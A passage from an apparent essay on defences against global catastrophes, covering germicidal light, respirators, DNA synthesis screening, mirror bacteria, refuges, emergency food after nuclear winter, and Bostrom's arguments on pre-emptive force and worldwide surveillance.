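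Esvelt hoped employers would pay for far-UVC lamps, because infectious disease costs the American economy about $300 billion a year. At 2022 prices, lamps for 100 square metres cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year, which an employer would be unlikely to pay for 12 per cent fewer colds. Far-UVC LEDs should eventually be cheaper, but Esvelt thought they would need to become at least 50 times more efficient to compete.

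Two people talking can also infect each other before the lamps have time to work. Esvelt calculated that preventing this would take about 1 millijoule per square centimetre every second. Over an eight-hour day, that adds up to 60 times the American exposure limit for skin, so he proposed lamps that brighten only when people speak, cough or sneeze.

### Respirators

A respirator works at close range, so it complements clean air well. The simplest kind is a tight-fitting filter mask. In a powered respirator, a battery-driven pump blows filtered air into the mask, so a small gap at the edge matters less.

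Esvelt worked through a hypothetical case using measles, one of the most contagious diseases known. A patient might give off 100 infectious units a minute, each lingering for 100 minutes, so someone sharing a small room could be exposed to as many as 10,000 units. A powered respirator with a HEPA filter in perfect condition would reduce this to between one and six. One unit may be enough to infect a person, so he would add ultraviolet LEDs to kill the rest.

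Trials of ordinary respirators have been less encouraging. In a 2022 study by Mark Loeb and colleagues, about 1,000 health workers wore either filter respirators or medical masks while treating COVID-19 patients. About 9.3 per cent of the respirator group caught the disease, compared with 10.5 per cent of the mask group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers in both groups could also have caught the virus at home or in the canteen. *Lessons learned from using high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filtration units*, an interview study from the English care-home trial, cites a meta-analysis that found limited health benefits from respirators and personal air purifiers outside the workplace.

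These results reflect how people use respirators in ordinary life more than how well the equipment filters air. Health workers would have a much stronger reason to keep their masks on in a pandemic that killed most of the people it infected. But they would have to wear them for whole shifts, perhaps for months, and Esvelt acknowledged that nobody had yet developed equipment comfortable and reliable enough for this.

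Esvelt would reserve the first masks for essential workers. Food, water, energy and policing employ about 4.6 per cent of Americans, and healthcare and critical manufacturing bring the total to roughly 10 per cent. He thought a stockpile for one person in seven should cost less than $300 a person. That is cheap if it keeps a society working, but people need to have the masks before they are exposed to the virus.

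### Stopping the pathogen at its source

The best argument for screening orders of synthetic DNA is that if nobody can obtain the pathogen, it doesn't matter how it would have spread or whether a vaccine would have worked.

The United States tightened its DNA screening rules on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, reports that anyone with federal money for life-science research must now buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that approved screening software has not authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in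 October 2027.

The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve only private customers therefore have little reason to pay for screening, and they can undercut firms that do. Large American suppliers have asked Congress to make screening compulsory for the whole market. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the policy, the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall adds that the rules leave out benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter a pathogen without synthesising its DNA from scratch.

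Suppliers abroad are another gap. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign firms may adopt American standards anyway to sell to American customers.

Esvelt believes that secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity group, has less ambitious targets for 2030. It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, an order to a randomly chosen supplier would still have a 28 per cent chance of getting through, roughly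 a fourfold reduction. The 72 per cent chance of detection might deter people, but only if they can't find out which suppliers are careless, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep this uncertain.

Screening software also needs regular updates. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences evaded the software in computer tests. The study did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before it was published.

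Esvelt would also limit research that identifies pandemic viruses. He proposes a "pandemic test-ban treaty", modelled on the bans on nuclear tests, and compulsory insurance against catastrophic accidents. Supporters of the research argue that finding dangerous animal viruses early helps the world prepare for them. Esvelt thinks it would lead to about a hundred times as many deaths as it prevented, because most animal viruses never reach people, while a published list would help anyone who wanted to cause a pandemic. His estimate depends on how likely misuse is, which nobody knows, but publishing the list could be a bad idea even if his exact figure is wrong. Restricting a few kinds of experiment is also much less intrusive than policing individual scientists.

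### Is clean air active or passive?

Esvelt calls germicidal light a passive defence, because it works while people go about their lives, and respirators an active one, because people must choose to wear them. This distinction separates standing measures from triggered ones. Under the main test, the labels are reversed. Germicidal light is active because it destroys the pathogen, while a respirator is passive because it protects the wearer but leaves the virus in the room.

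The main test seems to fit rather poorly here. A HEPA filter in the ceiling counts as active and the same filter in a respirator counts as passive, although both catch the virus before someone inhales it. The ceiling filter counts as active because it cleans shared air, which protects people who have done nothing to protect themselves. For pandemic planning, though, it is more useful to know whether a measure is standing or triggered, because a triggered measure fails if nobody notices the outbreak.

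| Measure | Active or passive? | Standing or triggered? | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine developed during the outbreak | Passive, with an active side effect | Triggered | Very fast spread, or a pathogen that evades vaccines |
| Filtered or ultraviolet-treated air | Active | Standing | Spread by touch, blood, sex, insects, food or water |
| Stockpiled respirators | Passive | Triggered | The same routes, or spread that nobody notices |
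| DNA synthesis screening | Active | Standing | A careless supplier, or a pathogen from nature or an existing laboratory stock |

Clean air also avoids most of the problems that active safeguards cause elsewhere. It doesn't threaten rival states and would be hard to turn into a weapon.

### Silent spread and mirror bacteria

A person can spread HIV for years before feeling ill. A respiratory virus that behaved like this could reach most of the world while stockpiled respirators sat unused. Air-cleaning equipment would slow such a virus from the first day, even if nobody knew the virus existed, and this is the strongest reason to install the equipment in advance. But clean air would do nothing against a virus that spread through sex and blood, as HIV does. Early detection would then be the main hope, because people could change their behaviour even if decades of research produced no vaccine,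 as has happened with HIV.

*Mirror bacteria* would be harder to stop than any virus. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody can build one yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape much of the immune system, which recognises germs by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack them either. Scientists are uncertain how well mirror bacteria would grow outside a laboratory, since much natural food would have the wrong form for them, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images and would suit them.

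Filters would still trap mirror bacteria, which are no smaller than ordinary ones, and ultraviolet light would still damage their DNA. But the bacteria might infect people through wounds or food as well as air, and might kill crops and wild plants. Vaccines might provoke only a weak immune response. Standard sequencing would probably miss the bacteria because the enzymes it uses cannot read mirror-image DNA.

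That leaves prevention. The 38 scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows they are safe. They thought the technology was at least a decade away, so a ban could start before any company or army depended on mirror bacteria. If the ban failed, the outdoors might stay dangerous indefinitely, as it would with Drexler's replicators, and even a small group in a sealed shelter would need to grow food without letting the bacteria in.

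## Refuges and emergency food

Humanity avoids extinction if enough people survive a catastrophe, stay fed and can rebuild, whether the cause is an asteroid, a war, a virus or a danger that nobody has thought of yet. A *refuge* is a place that can keep a group of people alive through a global catastrophe and able to rebuild, either because people have prepared it or because of its location.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten separate dangers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone this century. A perfect defence against one of them would cut the total risk from about 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Refuges that gave humanity an even chance of surviving any of the ten would cut it to 0.5 per cent. One country could also build refuges without threatening its rivals or asking anyone else to give anything up.

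This argument depends on refuges working against most dangers. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) reviewed catastrophe scenarios that other writers had proposed and found few in which a new refuge would make the difference between recovery and extinction.

### What a refuge needs

*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) emphasizes that refuges should be isolated and self-sufficient, and adds that the best protection also requires independence from the Earth's surface. People living underground or on another world would have to produce their own food and deal with their own waste.

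How long people must stay in a refuge depends on the hazard. Ordinary fallout loses most of its radioactivity within weeks. A *cobalt bomb*, a hypothetical nuclear weapon with a cobalt casing, would scatter cobalt-60, which loses half its radioactivity every 5.26 years. It would take about 53 years to fall to a thousandth of its original level, and most shelters hold no more than about a year's food. Beckstead found no public record of anyone building a cobalt bomb, though, and early research suggested that the fallout would probably not spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

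Estimates of how many people a refuge needs are rough. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Beckstead discusses, argued that as few as 100 permanent residents would significantly improve humanity's chances. Jason Matheny, another supporter of refuges, pointed out that fewer than 100 founders originally populated the Americas and Polynesia. These cases show that a group this small can succeed but not how often, because groups that died out left no descendants to study. A single fire or epidemic could also kill all 100 people if they lived in one place. If the group avoided such accidents and grew by 1 per cent a year, it would take about 1,800 years to reach eight billion.

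The people in a refuge must include enough women and men of childbearing age, but planners have sometimes overlooked this. For example, Mount Weather, an American government bunker, began as an all-male facility.

Choosing the occupants' skills is harder. Hanson thought that 100 people could not run an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one, so machines would break down and most books would be useless. He suggested filling a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and their tools. That might keep people alive, but Beckstead notes that societies without advanced technology may be less likely to redevelop it. Some historians think industry arose only because of an unusual scientific culture in Europe. If they are right, the survivors might live for thousands of years without rebuilding an advanced civilisation, which could still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's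 definition.

### Where a new refuge would make a difference

Many people already live or work in places that could serve as refuges. Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for its whole population and four and a half months of food. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, most with crews of over 100 who could stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern infrastructure and rarely meet anyone who could infect them.

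A new refuge therefore has to do more than keep its residents alive. They must also be able to help civilisation recover in some way that survivors elsewhere could not. Beckstead's analysis leaves only a narrow band of catastrophes that meet this condition:

| Kind of catastrophe | Examples | Would a new refuge matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Alien invasion, gray goo, some physics accidents | No, the residents would die too |
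| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | No, most people would survive anyway |
| Very long environmental damage | Climate change, a nearby supernova | Very little |
| Rapid killing of nearly everyone | Engineered pandemic, cobalt bomb | Possibly, if nobody else survived |
| Global food crisis | Asteroid, supervolcano, nuclear war | Possibly, if the refuge stayed isolated |
| Social collapse | Severe pandemic or world war | Possibly, by keeping skilled people together |

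In a food crisis, a refuge's supplies would be tiny compared with the world's grain stores, livestock and fisheries. Their advantage would be that hungry outsiders might not find them. If everyone shared the remaining food equally, or fought over it, there might not be enough for anyone to last until harvests recovered. A hidden group could escape that outcome, but so could an armed gang that seized a grain store.

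After a social collapse, the refuge would likewise hold only a small share of the surviving farmers and engineers, but they would be in one place with food and tools while other survivors were scattered. Beckstead thought this advantage deserved more attention than the possibility that the refuge would hold the last people alive.

He also expected unforeseen disasters to follow the same pattern as known ones, which is the weakest part of his analysis. He doubted that any pandemic could reach every isolated group, unless it spread through animals or the environment. Mirror bacteria might spread that way, which could leave people in sealed shelters as the only survivors, at least for a while.

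### Islands

An island nation can shelter millions of people along with their farms, hospitals and universities, so it avoids many of the problems of a bunker with 100 residents. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. They scored each state in nine areas covering its location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the others well behind.

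Their later study, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, combined 14 indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. According to Newswise, Japan and Cuba came fourth and fifth, and the indices included education, military capability, health security and vulnerability to climate change. The scores depend on which indices the researchers chose and how they weighted them, but the same three countries led both rankings.

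Neither ranking shows that a country could close its borders in time. The 1918 influenza pandemic suggests how much this matters. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* found that strict control of shipping delayed influenza or kept it out in at least four places, and it lists American Samoa among those with lower death rates. In neighbouring Western Samoa, influenza killed about a fifth of the population (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005, *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands*).

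Closing a border is expensive, so governments may hesitate. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* found that closure could be worth its cost in a very severe pandemic if it had some chance of working. Closure would fail against a virus that spread unnoticed for months. Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving* lists tsunamis and diseases carried by birds as further dangers to islands.

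### Harvests without sunlight

Soot from burning cities, sulphur from a volcano or dust from an asteroid impact could dim sunlight across the world. Rain soon washes most smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. This is how a nuclear war could cause a *nuclear winter*, in which crops fail even in countries that no bomb has hit.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Xia and colleagues modelled six wars that would produce between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. An earlier version of their study, which Boyd and Wilson summarise, gives these falls in the calories that each country produces:

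| Country | 5 million tonnes of soot | 27 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13% | 59% | 97% |
| France | 4% | 30% | 98% |
| Russia | 14% | 73% | 100% |
| United States | 11% | 59% | 99% |

The amount of soot is very uncertain because researchers don't know how much of a modern city would burn, how high the smoke would rise or how much of it rain would remove. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, offers no estimate of its own. According to the review, a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, the amount some earlier studies assumed.

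These uncertainties multiply. If the number of explosions, the material burned per explosion and the share of smoke reaching the stratosphere could each be half or twice the best guess, the amount of soot could be between one-eighth and eight times the central estimate. The three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but even a moderate error could mean the difference between a bad harvest and a global famine.

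Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interests have influenced their judgement. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how high smoke rises. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

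Emergency food would be useful even if the sceptics are right about nuclear war. Boyd and Wilson cite estimates that volcanic eruptions large enough to cause concern happen once every 680 to 2,100 years, or a roughly 5 to 14 per cent chance per century. Most of these eruptions would do far less damage than the worst nuclear winter.

### Which countries could feed themselves

Boyd and Wilson applied the modelled crop losses to 38 island nations. They looked for those that could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, about enough to avoid weight loss. Only five passed in the case with 150 million tonnes of soot. These are the figures from before peer review, which changed some of the numbers but not the main conclusions:

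| Country | Normal production (kilocalories per person per day) | Production in a severe nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 |

Australia could feed another 85 million people. New Zealand could meet about 90 per cent of its calorie needs from the milk powder it now exports, even after the fall in production.

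But producing milk powder requires tankers, factories, electricity and packaging. New Zealand imports its refined fuel and many machine parts, and these imports might stop after a war in the Northern Hemisphere. Boyd and Wilson thought one failure could then lead to another until people lived much as they did in the eighteenth century. They disagreed with Ord, who found it hard to see why New Zealand would not keep most of its technology. They proposed stocks of seed and spare parts, farm machinery that runs on electricity or local biofuel, and plans for rationing. Many of these would also be useful in peacetime.

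*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents and concluded that nowhere is resilient to every global catastrophe. Australia does best across the widest range of catastrophes, but its alliance with the United States could make it a target. The traits that make a country resilient also conflict, because remote islands tend to lack heavy industry and industrial countries tend to depend on trade. Jehn and colleagues call the country results illustrative. These results are based partly on how often the literature named or implied each country, so they reflect what researchers have chosen to study.

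### Unusual foods

People elsewhere would need food that grows with little sunlight or warmth. Jehn and colleagues describe several possibilities:

- Seaweed could still grow in parts of the tropics, especially around the Pacific.
- Factories could grow bacteria on methane, the main component of natural gas, and turn them into protein.
- Fungi can grow on wood, which would be plentiful in heavily forested countries.
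- Paper mills, breweries and biorefineries could switch to making food.

Farmers could also plant hardier crops. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* calculates that one person could live on 326 square metres of sugar beet and 18 square metres of spinach grown in city gardens. A city of a million people would need 344 square kilometres, which is more growing space than most cities that size have. The calculation uses normal yields, so a dark, cold year would require even more land. Cutting food waste would help only a little, according to Xia and colleagues.

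Stockpiling enough ordinary food would be simpler but very expensive. A person eating 2,200 kilocalories a day needs about 230 kilograms of grain a year. Eight billion people would need 1.8 billion tonnes, which would cost around $550 billion at an assumed $300 a tonne, before storage costs. The shortage could last several years. Buying so much grain would also raise prices for people who already struggle to afford food.

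Preparing to make new foods should cost much less, since governments would initially pay mainly for research, trial factories and plans. But companies would have to build or convert most of the factories after the disaster, perhaps without reliable power or imported parts. People would still have to live on stored food until production caught up. A country that banned food exports could also cause famine among its neighbours.

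### Cheaper shelters against disease

Informal estimates of the cost of a bunker able to withstand a catastrophic pandemic range from $200 million to $20 billion, including about twenty years of operation. They vary so much because designers disagree about how much power the bunker needs, whether an enemy might attack its air intakes, and how residents could change contaminated filters from inside.

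Some people who work on biosecurity now favour much simpler shelters. A fan blows outside air through a HEPA filter into a sealed room, keeping the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through any gaps instead of in. Hospitals already use such rooms to protect patients with very weak immune systems. One good filter lets through about 3 in 10,000 of the particles that are hardest to catch, and two in a row would let through roughly one in 11 million. In practice, more particles would probably get in around the edge of a badly fitted filter than through it.

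Four people need roughly 100 cubic metres of fresh air an hour, which a small fan can supply, and a year's grain for one person costs about $70 at the price assumed above. Many households could therefore shelter this way, and the survivors would have far more skills and genetic variety than the occupants of any bunker. Living this way for months is the hard part, because somebody has to bring in water, remove waste and go outside for repairs without carrying the pathogen back, and one infected person could infect everyone in the room.

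### Are refuges worth building?

A small refuge saves very few of the people alive today, so its value depends mostly on how much weight one gives to future generations and how likely extinction is. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, have put the chance that an engineered pathogen causes extinction by 2100 at about 1 in 10,000. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century, though his figure includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

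Suppose that a refuge for 100 people costs $1 billion, lasts twenty years and always works (all invented):

| Source of the estimate | Chance of catastrophe in 20 years | Cost per resident saved | Cost per extinction prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | About 1 in 40,000 | $400 billion | $40 trillion |
| Ord | About 1 in 150 | $1.5 billion | $150 billion |

No health ministry would pay either price to save one life. Someone who cares greatly about future generations might pay the last figure, but nobody can test which probability is more accurate. The example also overstates the refuge's value by assuming that nobody else would survive, which Beckstead thought very unlikely. He suspected that preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or learning to expand food production quickly, would do more good.

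Emergency food escapes part of this objection because it could save billions of living people in disasters that fall well short of extinction.

Refuges may also weaken efforts to prevent a disaster, because wealthy people and political leaders who expect to survive in a bunker may do less to protect everyone else. But many governments already have bunkers for their leaders, and a refuge full of ordinary volunteers would not make those leaders any safer. The worry applies more to private shelters for the rich than to grain reserves or filters for every home.

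Nuclear winter raises a less obvious version of the same problem. Ross describes the theory of "self-assured destruction", which holds that even a successful nuclear attack would ruin the attacker's own harvests. A country that could feed itself through the winter would lose that reason for restraint. But it would still have to fear retaliation, and most of the people who would otherwise starve live in countries with no say in whether to attack, so the loss of restraint seems a poor reason to leave them without food.

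Others doubt that survivors would recover. Small groups might lose essential knowledge, and earlier generations have used up much of the easily reached oil and coal. But survivors of most disasters would inherit roads, houses, tools and refined metal that their ancestors lacked. People also lived through the Toba supereruption about 74,000 years ago with far less knowledge. Toba is good evidence that humans can survive a volcanic winter, but weak evidence about whether they could rebuild industry, which people have developed from scratch only once.

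### Enemies and tyrants

People in a refuge can outlast dust or fallout, but an intelligent enemy can wait until their food runs out, search for the heat and air vents of a hidden bunker, and try again after a failure. Building more refuges also helps less against such an enemy, because an enemy who finds one learns how to find others. For this reason Beckstead expected refuges to achieve little against invading aliens or a runaway AI.

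Human enemies are usually too weak to hunt down every survivor. A terrorist group might release a virus but be unable to reach people on remote islands, so refuges could defeat its plan. Refuges might also deter someone who wanted to kill everyone, if that person knew about them and believed they would work. But publicizing the refuges would make them easier to attack.

A lasting world tyranny could be an existential catastrophe without killing many people, so the people in a refuge would have no empty world to resettle. They would have to stay hidden for as long as the regime lasted, perhaps for centuries, and then persuade or defeat a population millions of times larger than their own. They might preserve banned books and the memory of freer institutions, which would be valuable if the regime fell for some other reason. Shelter and stored food would do nothing to bring down the regime,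 which could use them to survive disasters itself.

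## Pre-emptive action and worldwide surveillance

People in a refuge can do little about an enemy who keeps hunting for them. Governments could instead try to stop dangerous states, groups and individuals before they do harm. These measures are active safeguards that target the source of the hazard. Most are coercive, and attacking a laboratory or installing a camera in every home would affect many people who have done nothing wrong.

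### Force as a last resort

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) recommended more research, a framework for countries to share the costs of safety, funding for work such as asteroid surveys, and developing defensive technologies before the dangerous ones they counter. It also proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb for moral choices, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential disaster. Its controversial recommendation was that powerful states should stay ready to use force pre-emptively, without worldwide consent, if nothing else would prevent such a disaster.

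Because the first existential catastrophe would also be the last, countries would have to agree on precautions beforehand, but worldwide agreements are slow and sometimes impossible. Bribing the countries that held out might not work, because each would have a reason to bargain for more.

Bostrom imagined a situation in which a leading laboratory has just built one of Drexler's assemblers, plans for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, nobody has a defence against them, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. He argued that states should then limit the use of assemblers and monitor them everywhere until defences are ready. He said states should first put pressure on any country that refuses to join, and use force only if persuasion fails.

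Pre-emptive force should be no greater than necessary. The attackers might owe compensation to the people of the target country, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' decision. Bostrom also wanted the moral debate to happen early, because democracies find it hard to act without public support and could not wait for a disaster to convince voters.

He justified the attack as something close to self-defence, arguing that a government developing such a technology without adequate regulation would endanger the world more than one firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. His argument is fairly persuasive within the hypothetical, which stipulates that catastrophe is very likely and that no other remedy exists. Real governments, however, would have to rely on intelligence reports and disputed forecasts. The American and British governments justified the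 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

A strike must also prevent more danger than it creates. It lowers the total risk only if:

Chance that the project causes a catastrophe × chance that the strike prevents it > chance that the strike causes one

Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a strike has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it (both figures are invented). The strike makes sense only if it has less than a 5 per cent chance of starting a war that ends in existential catastrophe. A strike on a small country might well meet this condition, but one on a nuclear power might not.

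The chance of lasting success looks low in Bostrom's example, because other laboratories are close behind. One attack would only delay development, and the attackers would then have to watch every laboratory in the world. They would also have a much weaker claim to be acting for everyone if they kept the technology for themselves, as Drexler's leading force would have done, whereas Bostrom's rules would at least bind the coalition's own members too.

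### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom returned to the problem without assuming any particular technology. He developed his earlier comparison of research to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

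Bostrom's main illustration is nuclear weapons, which require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

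Szilard could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the American government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have speculated about the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, since in the pessimistic one law and order break down entirely.

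The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated more carefully, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly disapprove of the act.
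- No institution can reliably get states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is well short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose the lower threshold because he thought that even this much harm could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

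He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy, and a few people want it | Easy nuclear weapons | Near-perfect policing in every state |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by doing enormous harm | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
| 2b | Many people each gain by doing slight harm | Much worse global warming | National laws, plus global governance |
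| 0 | Responsible people use a technology with a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone shows it |

Whether a technology creates a type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

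For type 0, Bostrom points to an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists had calculated that the bomb would yield 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, scientists had also calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He considers it lucky that the mistake was in the 1954 calculation rather than the 1945 one.

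### Why milder remedies fall short

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals much more effectively and governing relations between states. He thinks only the last two could work in general.

Stopping all technological development would cause permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. Slowing particular technologies is more sensible. He would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making bombs easier to build. But delay cannot solve the problem if defence is still harder than attack once the technologies for both are mature.

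Changing people's motives would greatly reduce the risk only if it worked on almost everyone. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people today. Halving that number would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that devastation could take anywhere from 1 to 100,000 attackers, with each tenfold step equally likely. There would then be a 78 per cent chance that 8,000 attackers would be enough, and a 72 per cent chance that 4,000 would be. Bostrom similarly guesses that halving the residual would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

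Ordinary temptation is also hard to overcome. Bostrom imagines a private act that saves people a little money but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects a saving of less than 1 per cent of income might be enough to tempt that many people.

Secrecy fails when other people can make the same discovery, restricting materials fails when they are already in every home, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter people who don't mind dying. The remaining options are policing and global governance, and Bostrom thinks some dangers would require both. A state with perfect control over its citizens could still launch a nuclear war. A treaty would not stop someone from making a virus at home unless every state policed its own people, and some would refuse.

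### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. Computers would analyse the pictures and sound in real time. If they detected something suspicious, a "freedom officer" would watch the feed and could ask the wearer for an explanation or send the police or a drone. People could remove the tag only in places with enough other sensors. Software would blur intimate body parts, and people and machines would monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments might use such a system.

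He calculated that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output in total. It might save money by preventing ordinary crime.

Accuracy would probably be a bigger obstacle than cost. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters in a population of 8 billion, and the system wrongly flags 1 innocent person in 1,000 and misses 1 plotter in 1,000 (both rates are invented). It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or about 1,000 for every plotter, and miss eight plotters. The system would still have saved civilisation if each of those eight could destroy only one city, but not if each could release a virus that killed billions.

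Without universal monitoring, frightened governments might turn to cruder measures, such as Bostrom's example of imprisoning anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom argues that if there are technologies that would destroy civilisation by default, only very effective policing and global governance would give civilisation a general ability to survive them. He calls this a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen both, meaning a reason in their favour that others may outweigh. Its strength depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. He offers no overall judgement and does not say that anyone should build the panopticon he describes.

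He suggests starting with much narrower measures, such as tracking important laboratory equipment, checking the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous organisms, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling synthesis machines to anyone.

Still, he is sympathetic to preparing the larger system early, because he doubts there would be time to build it after a black ball appeared. Reliable worldwide surveillance would take many years to set up, while the warning might last hours or days. For example, a laboratory could publish an apparently harmless result, and a blogger could explain a week later how to kill millions with it. International agreement might take even longer. The superpowers lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament.

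Bostrom discusses the possibility of building the surveillance system in advance but leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it on. Designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent bodies to approve each use, and by showing officials only the information they need. Bostrom adds that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built during a crisis. However, a government that took power in the crisis would inherit a working system.

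### The danger from governments

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a worldwide surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. It treats Bostrom's panopticon as more of a plan than he does. It quotes his statement that no state could be allowed to leave its citizens unmonitored, but he was writing about a hypothetical biotechnology that could kill billions in a single use. The essay's objections are still serious, and several apply to much weaker surveillance systems.

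Governments have committed or started most of the worst atrocities. According to the essay, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. Neither reached Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world, but they came closer than any terrorist has. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a world government might prevent the wars between states that caused some of these deaths. It is also weak evidence about weapons that individuals have never had. But it is a good reason to doubt that giving states more power would make people safer.

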